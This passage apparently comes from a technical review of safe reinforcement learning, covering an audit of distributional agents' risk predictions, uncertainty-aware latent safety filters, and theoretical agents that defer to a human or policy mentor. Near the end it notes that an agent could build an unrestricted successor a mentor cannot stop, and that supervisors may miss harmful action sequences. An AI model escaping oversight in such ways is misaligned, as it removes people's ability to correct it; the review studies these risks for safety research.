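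Two tests compared each claim with the rollouts. The first confirmed a trade-off if the measured gap was larger than noise alone would produce. To estimate the noise, Prasad split the rollouts of a single action into two halves and computed the gap between them, which would be zero with unlimited data. The second test refuted a claim if the predicted gap was above the 97.5th percentile of the gaps obtained by resampling the rollouts. Some of the hundreds of tests would succeed by chance, so Prasad used a standard correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 10%.

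Refuting a claim shows only that the agent exaggerated the trade-off; a weaker one might still exist. The audit can also be inconclusive, and it can rarely refute a claim of a very small trade-off.

### Large claims without real trade-offs

The table shows the share of claims in the top 2% that the audit refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
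| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After the correction, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states, although it could typically detect gaps above about 0.07. The average correlation between predicted and measured gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of algorithm and game.

The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the ball was already lost. All 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, but the agent predicted two overlapping distributions with a gap of up to 0.44. Such states made up a fifth of QR-DQN's strongest Breakout predictions.

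Prasad's audit refuted 80% of QR-DQN's strongest claims in Breakout and 91% in Asterix, even when it covered only states where information hidden from the screen made little difference. In other states, a wide distribution might be justified because the agent can't see the game's full state.

Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's claims at random among its audited states. The audit refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled claims and 79% of the real ones, so the agents placed their claims no better than chance. This comparison and the low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because if a game has practically no real trade-offs, there is no right place to put a claim, and the measured gaps vary mostly through noise, so nothing can correlate with them. The results show that the agents predicted trade-offs where there were none to detect, but not how well they would have ranked real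 ones.

More training didn't make QR-DQN's claims more accurate in Breakout. The audit refuted 81% of its strongest claims after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, the claims of higher-scoring agents were no more accurate. The audit also refuted all 14 of the strongest claims from a professionally trained QR-DQN agent for the full version of Breakout. For the full version of Seaquest, it refuted only 2 of 14, because the claims were small.

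### Two convincing but wrong audits

An audit that confirms nothing may itself be broken, and two of Prasad's earlier audits were. In the first, copying the game also copied the state of its random number generator. Every restart then replayed the same future, so the game seemed to involve no chance and every claim came out false in the audit. The program gave no error message, and Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with randomly appearing objects was behaving predictably. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

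The second audit made the opposite mistake and counted sampling noise as real differences. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, and because the gap between them can't be negative, the noise doesn't average out to zero. With 200 rollouts per action in one highly variable Breakout state, noise alone produced a gap that averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of cases. Prasad had counted any gap above 0.05 as real, so the audit appeared to confirm two thirds of the claims. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so increasing them from 200 to 2,000 divides it by about 3.2. The final audit also measures the noise separately for each state.

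To check the final version, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor where the correct answers are known. At each step, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 0.5 + *g* or 0.5 − *g* with equal probability. The agent can see the size of *g* for every step. Both options have the same mean reward, so when *g* is above zero they differ only in risk.

The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states (97%). In the other four, *g* was zero, so there was no trade-off to confirm. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.92. In a harder version, with gambles as small as 0.05, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every gamble size. The correlation there was 0.89.

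The audit can therefore detect real trade-offs, and QR-DQN can learn them. But the corridor is an easy case because the size of each gamble is visible and the reward is immediate. In a game, risk may arise from a chain of events many steps later, and Prasad had no test with known answers for this kind of delayed risk.

### Advice that helped in one game and hurt in another

Even if the predicted distributions are wrong, they might still identify the safer action. Prasad checked this in the top 2% of states, using only those where the rollouts showed a clear difference in CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes. One rule picked the action with the higher predicted CVaR, and the other picked the one with the higher predicted mean. The table shows how often each rule chose the truly safer action.

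| | QR-DQN, by CVaR | QR-DQN, by mean | C51, by CVaR | C51, by mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

With QR-DQN, the cautious rule was much better in Breakout, worse than chance in Seaquest and no better than chance in Asterix. With C51, ignoring risk worked better in all three games. With IQN, the cautious rule did better in Breakout (79% against 42%) and worse in Asterix (47% against 73%). Each figure in the table comes from only 14 to 35 states, so the percentages are uncertain, but the poor result in Seaquest is unlikely to be luck. When Prasad used the worst quarter of outcomes instead of the worst tenth, the cautious rule with QR-DQN was right only 24% of the time there, a result that random guessing would produce less than one time in a thousand.

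The audit found no trade-offs in these games, so the safer action was probably also better on average in most of these states. If so, the Breakout advice helped mainly by correcting errors in the predicted means. Prasad found no way to tell from the agent alone whether its advice would help or hurt.

### Why three repairs failed

Prasad first trained QR-DQN to maximize CVaR instead of the mean. The agents still played well, but the audit refuted 88–98% of their strongest claims and confirmed none.

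Averaging the distributions predicted by five networks, instead of using a single network, reduced the share of strongest claims that the audit refuted from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, the only ones it confirmed in any of the games. The test didn't use disagreement between the networks as a warning. That might have been more useful, because separately trained agents rarely made the same false claim. For a typical strong claim, the other agents trained on the same game predicted a gap only 4% as large.

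The last repair was recalibration, which adjusts the size of the predicted gaps to match the measured ones while keeping their order. It worked well on RiskyGrid. On the games, it shrank the largest predicted gaps to 12–22% of their size, and the adjusted agent no longer identified any trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the predictions contained no usable information about risk. That may be right, but even a perfect correction would shrink every predicted gap towards zero in a game without detectable trade-offs.

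The experiment shows that passing a calibration test isn't enough, since an agent can pass by never predicting a difference in risk. SEVI's well-calibrated critic had the related weakness of missing many failures under shifted conditions.

### Chance is not ignorance

The audit compares predictions with the randomness in the environment, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Most methods for cautious exploration rely mainly on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. An agent that has rarely seen a lost ball in Breakout has reason to be unsure of what follows, even though the outcome is fixed. The audit would count a wide prediction there as false, but the prediction could still be a useful warning that the agent lacks data. The audit didn't test whether wide predictions mark the states where an agent is most often wrong.

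It also didn't measure harm. The games have no separate safety cost, and none of the agents used uncertainty to explore more carefully. The results are therefore a reason to distrust an agent's explanation of which action is riskier, but they aren't evidence that cautious agents have more accidents.

Poor estimates can even reduce an agent's accidents if they make it refuse many actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a planner steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a block, and a safety filter braked whenever it rated an action too dangerous. One filter used an internal representation of the camera image that no longer showed the block. It made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 tested pairs that differed only in the block's position. Yet it cut the share of episodes ending in a collision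 from 48% to 4%.

The filter that couldn't see the block kept collisions low by stopping the ball so often that the ball reached only 39% of the goals, compared with 72% without a filter. With a filter that could see the block, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, and collisions occurred in 7% of episodes. If only collisions were counted, the filter that couldn't see the block would rank higher.

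Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold with conformal prediction, using recorded dangerous actions kept out of training. This guarantees that a filter accepts at most a chosen share of dangerous actions, however bad its estimates, as long as new dangers come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. With a limit of 2%, the two filters accepted 1.8% and 2.1% of recorded test hazards, which is within sampling error of the limit. But the first refused 30% of safe actions and the second only 16%. Despite similar overall rates of accepted hazards, the first accepted 15% of those caused by the block and the second accepted 3%.

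### A filter that treats the unfamiliar as dangerous

These are latent safety filters. A world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions will change it. The filter uses these predictions to determine when a fallback policy should take over. But the world model may wrongly predict a harmless outcome for something it was not trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a hazard missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

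Their method, UNISafe, counts an unfamiliar transition as a failure too. It trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state, with each member predicting a distribution $f_k$, and measures the ensemble's disagreement as

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k),$$

where *K* is the number of members and *H* is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, *u* is large. The score is therefore meant to respond to epistemic uncertainty and not to chance.

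Seo and colleagues choose the threshold using conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. For a real robot arm playing Jenga, they had 30 such trajectories. For each trajectory, they found the level that 90% of its scores stayed below, then set the threshold at the 28th smallest of the 30 levels. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of having at least 90% of its scores below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognize any particular share of unfamiliar ones.

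UNISafe then learns to avoid both kinds of failure in advance, entirely within the world model. Leaving out discounting, it computes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\},$$

where *z* is the current latent state, *z′* is the next one after action *a*, and ℓ is negative if the state is a known failure or the transition leading to it was too uncertain. A negative *V* means that the model predicts such a failure whatever the agent does. The fallback policy takes over before *V* gets that low.

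The first test used a simulated car and training data with few examples of unsafe driving. LatentSafe, a filter without the uncertainty term, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, 63% of drives were safe with LatentSafe and 82% with UNISafe. Across all the safe starting positions, the shares were nearly equal, at 98% and 97%. When Seo and colleagues added enough unsafe examples to the training data, the two filters classified states equally well.

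In another version of the car task, where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the detection rate to 43%.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starting positions. The last row gives results for a simpler measure of ensemble disagreement that doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from chance.

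| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with the simpler measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The simpler measure prevented slightly more failures but often kept the arm from finishing. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore mainly avoided unnecessary caution.

For Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. The test didn't include successful sequences, so it doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move. The filter learned from recorded data, including 90 failed attempts at Jenga, so none of these tests measures harm during learning.

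### Harmless and dangerous novelty

A filter that avoids everything unfamiliar is useful only if unfamiliar situations tend to be dangerous. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by comparing a model's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with its uncertainty just before a safety violation. It describes two ways a model can fail. The model may detect novelty in general but assign low uncertainty to a braking distance it has learned wrongly, or its uncertainty may rise in every scene that looks unusual, causing needless interventions.

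Suppose a robot's uncertainty score is 0.8 in a harmless room with new wallpaper and 0.2 just before it hits a glass door. Any threshold low enough to prevent the collision would also stop the robot in the room. Recalibrating the score can't fix this if the room still scores higher than the door. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the comparison between uncertainty and real risk together with the violation rate, the reward and the share of plans that the system rejects, so that readers can see the drawbacks of the caution.

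In a small demonstration of a harmless change, Seo and colleagues altered the colour of the target block in Jenga. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the camera image differed much more from the training data, the system halted.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, later found both of the failures described in the survey in UNISafe. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble members had all learned the same outdated speed, so their predictions still agreed, and the uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. In another test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. After changes to the model's timing or its camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters tested, but it classified so many states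 as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

Their alternative uses the model's observed prediction errors. At each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. As the errors grow, the filter checks a wider range of states around its next prediction and bases its action on the worst of them. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the car steered away in time. On a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin, with delayed camera images, this method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. However, it can react only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the accident happens at the first error.

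The type of error used to adjust a safety filter also matters. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts its threshold during operation, using errors in the predicted safety value. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, those errors stayed at zero for several steps because the filter was comparing two outputs learned from the same wrong model.

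Ensembles can also become more confident as a world model's imagined path departs from reality. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied a type of world model that UNISafe also uses. When they started it from an unfamiliar state, its imagined path tended to drift back towards situations common in the training data. The ensemble's members agreed there, so uncertainty fell even though the path no longer matched reality. Disagreement was still informative about individual steps, so a filter that checks every transition, as UNISafe does, has a chance to catch the moment when the path goes wrong. A filter that checks only the end of a long path may miss the error.

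Hansen and Wang (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and compared three warning signals with its real prediction errors on 9,000 held-out sequences. All three signals, including how much the prediction varied when the model generated it repeatedly from different random noise, rose with the error. However, they had to divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because fast motion raised the signals too. They also measured errors in predicted images rather than harm, and a small error in the distance to a wall can cause a crash while a large error in the background may not matter.

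## Agents that defer to a mentor when unsure

Most of the safety proofs so far start from something already known to be safe, such as SafeOpt's first setting or SOOPER's prior policy. Research on agents in fully general environments explains why they need such outside help and proposes a way to provide it during learning. When the agent is unsure, it lets a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, choose the action. The mentor only has to do the job in its usual way without causing a disaster, whereas SEVI's fallback policy had to know how to escape from danger.

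### Why an agent can't make exploration safe by itself

The simplest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which motivates *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). An agent has two actions that it can't tell apart beforehand. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Estimating uncertainty doesn't help, because the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

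Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They allow any environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that have traps, never reset, and change their rules over time. They study a goal called asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent, in the long run, to do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap where no action earns any reward meets this standard, because it can do no better there.

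To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain sequence of buttons five times, with poor results, and never presses it again. Everything it has seen fits a world in which a sixth attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would forever fall short of the best possible reward. It must therefore make a sixth attempt and, by the same argument, a seventh. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

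Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since a person or an autopilot that could not destroy itself would have lost most of its normal abilities. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. The result holds for the known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. One of them is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

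The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. SafeOpt avoids the problem by assuming the function it measures is fixed and smooth, which rules out a world where the sixth attempt has a completely different result from the first five.

An agent can also avoid the problem by giving up on optimality. In another example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again then has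 an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent never does, even if the action starts giving 1 at step 200.

### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's habits if it let the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximizes expected reward. Because Mentee begins with only a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring approaches zero, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but it can still cause a disaster by acting on a wrong prediction when it is in control.

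Most work on such agents is purely theoretical, but Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Each square was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored by themselves, including Inq. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

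The other three agents had no mentor, so it isn't surprising that they fell into traps. Comparing Mentee with an agent that called the same mentor on a random 7% of steps would have been a better test of its rule for when to ask.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Mentee is cautious about exploring but not about acting on its own beliefs. The agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe is cautious about both. It ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

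$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi} .$$

$\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent has four models with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A shortcut is worth 0.9 in every model except the third, where it is worth 0.1. The usual route is worth 0.6 in all four. The shortcut has the higher average, 0.836. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first three models, so the shortcut's worst case is 0.1 and the agent takes the usual route. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first two and takes the shortcut.

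The agent decides whether to defer by sampling one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor, then calculating how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. The first is that, in the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of deferring approaches zero. This requires the agent to start with some belief, however small, in the true model of the world and in the mentor's true policy. The real rewards must also stay above some fixed positive number, so that a worst-case value of zero signals danger rather than an ordinary experience.

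The second result, on safety, covers any event that has never happened and that a program could recognize within certain limits on time and memory. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will almost certainly not cause it unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before the event, this model predicts the same observations as the true model, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

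If $w_E$ is the probability the agent gives this model at the start, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent causes the event first}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E} .$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The designers can't calculate $w_E$ for an event they haven't thought of, so they can't check whether their β is high enough to prevent it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a period first. The evidence from that period would raise the probability of both the true model and its pessimistic twin. If $w_E$ rose to 0.01, a β of 0.9999 would be enough.

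Cohen and Hutter argue that their agent can do better than one that only imitates the mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. Their agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also expect such agents to outperform people in realistic tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, but they offer this only as an informal argument.

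### Why a small risk per round isn't enough

The performance guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove bounds for a given number of rounds, without Bayesian beliefs. Their measure of success is the chance of getting through all *T* rounds without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding one in round *t*, given that none has happened before, this is the product

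$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t .$$

If an agent has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To raise that to 0.99, it needs a chance of about 0.99999 in each round.

Most guarantees in learning theory only ensure that the average shortfall per round approaches zero, which is too weak when an agent has to survive every round. Suppose an agent's risk per round is 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, it faces a 10% risk in each and has a 0.003% chance of surviving them all. Over 10,000 rounds, the risk per round falls to 1%, but the chance of surviving them all falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent's total risk, not just its average risk per round, therefore has to approach the mentor's as *T* grows.

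In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It therefore has to learn everything from the mentor.

What it learns for one input has to carry over to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If $\pi^m(x')$ is the mentor's action for input *x′*, then using that action for input *x* instead of the mentor's own choice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the inputs:

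$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment. LoSBO, the variant of SafeOpt that uses only a limit on slope, relies on a similar assumption, but its user has to supply *L*. The algorithm here doesn't need *L* as an input, although its guarantee is weaker when *L* is larger.

### When asking for help isn't enough

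Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalization and a perfect mentor, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, a million rounds with random inputs, and 1,000 questions to the mentor. With *L* = 1, the risky action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. But the agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest. It will take the risky action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 0.001%, compared with 100%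 for the mentor.

To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1. A policy for 10,000 unrelated sections needs a class with a dimension of 10,000. When this dimension is finite, they also assume that the inputs aren't too concentrated in one place.

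The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's. In other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has taken that policy's proposed action for a similar enough input before, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it queries the mentor. Learning the weights limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and querying on unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each difference can be. As the number of rounds grows, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds with a query approach zero.

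### One attempt, with no way back

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result on avoiding catastrophe to an agent that must also earn reward. The agent gets one attempt, with no resets, in an environment with infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave. They compare its reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent gets stuck with low reward when the mentor would have secured high reward permanently, this comparison counts the loss at every later step, whereas asymptotic optimality would not count it.

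The proof shows that an algorithm that is good enough at avoiding catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent may lose reward by taking a worse action than the mentor would in the same state, or by ending up in worse states. One mistake can lose the agent at most the reward of all *T* steps, so the expected loss is at most about *T* times the total extra risk. If that risk is 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the expected loss is at most about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000. As *T* grows, the loss per step approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

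Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this happens very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each state, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)} .$$

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help, over a million steps, is 3% if one number describes the state and 53% if ten do. With ten numbers, the bound would take 10²² steps to fall to 10%. The agent has to ask so many questions because it must cover the whole space of states with examples from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start instead.

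The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how far a new state is from familiar ones, and real detectors fall far short of this. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, for example, the uncertainty estimated by UNISafe's ensemble stayed low until the car crashed.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to Bayesian agents in fully general environments. They make the agent pessimistic more simply than Cohen and Hutter do, without searching for a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they can be as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a lot.

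In an example with *L* = 99, an agent expects a reward of 0.9 at every step if it continues as before. A new plan would give a reward of 1 at every step, but with probability *p* it leads to a reward of −99 forever. The plan's value is 1 − 100*p*, so the agent rejects it if *p* is above 0.001.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can predict is −1 or lower. If it is otherwise certain of a reward of 1, it defers when

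$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) \le -1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{2}{L+1} .$$

The agent defers once the probability of permanent loss reaches 0.02 for *L* = 99, or 0.002 for *L* = 999.

A mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried. At step *t*, this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor stays in control for a period that grows slowly with *t*. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as the best of its mentors on all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first *T* steps, a share that shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. Cohen and Hutter's agent had only one mentor, and they proved no such rate for it.

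In practice, the handover could take a very long time. With a discount of 0.99 and the schedule from the theorem, a mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and 26% of the time around step one billion. The detailed bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls in value over *T* steps, which can't exceed *T* anyway because each is at most 1. But with *L* = 99, one term of the bound, $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$, is alone larger than *T* for the first 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, so until then the theorem doesn't limit the agent's losses.

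### Simple events that have never happened

The safety theorem for this agent depends on how simple an event is. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's history whether event *E* has just happened. There is a constant *C* such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never causes *E* until one of the mentors has done so. The agent's prior includes every computable world and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every simple event, it therefore gives noticeable weight to a world in which the event brings a reward of −*L* forever. Until the event has happened, the agent can't rule that world out. If a mentor causes the event for the first time, the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below and a mentor stays in control, with a chance to repair the damage or shut the agent down.

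This theorem holds with certainty, whereas Cohen and Hutter's allows a small probability of failure. At the smallest *L* that meets the condition, the theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once a mentor has caused the event, the agent may cause it too. A larger *L* extends the protection to the next few occurrences. If the mentors are short programs, the agent also never takes an action that all of them would rule out, but a human mentor is unlikely to be a short program.

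The required *L* doubles with each additional bit. A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 characters of text, but covering it would require an *L* of about 10³⁰ even if *C* were zero. The agent would then defer at about a 10⁻³⁰ probability of permanent loss, and the performance bound, which grows with the square of *L*, would be useless for any realistic number of steps. With *L* = 99, the theorem covers no event that takes a program longer than six bits to recognize. Both theorems are correct, but no single value of *L* makes both useful for a real machine.

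Ebtekar and Cohen note that a larger *L* makes the agent more conservative, and that experiments are needed to find out whether an acceptable balance exists. The theorems give worst-case limits, so a real agent might behave much better than guaranteed. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that theory is still needed to predict how such an agent could fail and whether good experimental results would carry over to new situations.

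### What a working agent would need

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its predictions depend on every possible program, including those that run forever. Cohen and Hutter's agent can use a smaller set of models, but they say it is tractable only when that set is very simple. They expect better approximations of Bayesian reasoning to make pessimism more practical. Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate this kind of ideal prediction. If so, engineers might be able to train a similar pessimism into them.

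Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because they need a lot of computation, but their 2024 algorithm does too. It replaces the mentor's policy class with a finite list that may contain up to (41/ε)ᵈ policies, where *d* is the VC dimension and ε is the precision. With *d* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 10³⁶ policies. They mention methods that avoid writing out such a list.

All these agents treat novelty as a sign of danger, which it often isn't. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't tell good new events from bad ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent won't achieve it either. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe. Familiar dangers are a problem too, because once a mentor has caused an event, the agent may be free to repeat it.

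The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.999 per round, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the application. A mentor who is safe when working alone might also struggle after taking over from the agent in an unusual situation, which Ebtekar and Cohen say needs study. They also warn that an agent could create a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

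A supervisor who watches and blocks dangerous actions would interrupt the agent less. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better if the supervisor could recognize every danger, but they doubt that a supervisor could, because a complicated sequence of actions may be disastrous without looking dangerous. For example, a pilot might never perform such a sequence but still fail to recognize it when an autopilot begins it.

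The timing of a request for help also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, describes asking for help as a stopping problem. If the agent waits, it may find that it doesn't need help, but it may also take an irreversible step, after which help is less useful.

Some experimental evidence supports using uncertainty to decide when to ask, though it comes from much simpler settings. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared two ways for an image classifier to pass difficult cases to an expert: training it to decide when to defer, and deferring when an estimate of uncertainty was high. On images with added blur or noise, the trained rules became unreliable, while the uncertainty estimates worked better. Dropout was the weakest of the uncertainty estimates. Each image was a separate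 case, so a bad decision couldn't trap the system.

*ReDAct* (2026) applies deferral to sequences of actions. A small language model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over for that step if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. An episode counts as a failure if the agent runs out of steps before completing the task. The success rate therefore shows whether the larger model helps complete tasks, but not whether it prevents irreversible harm.
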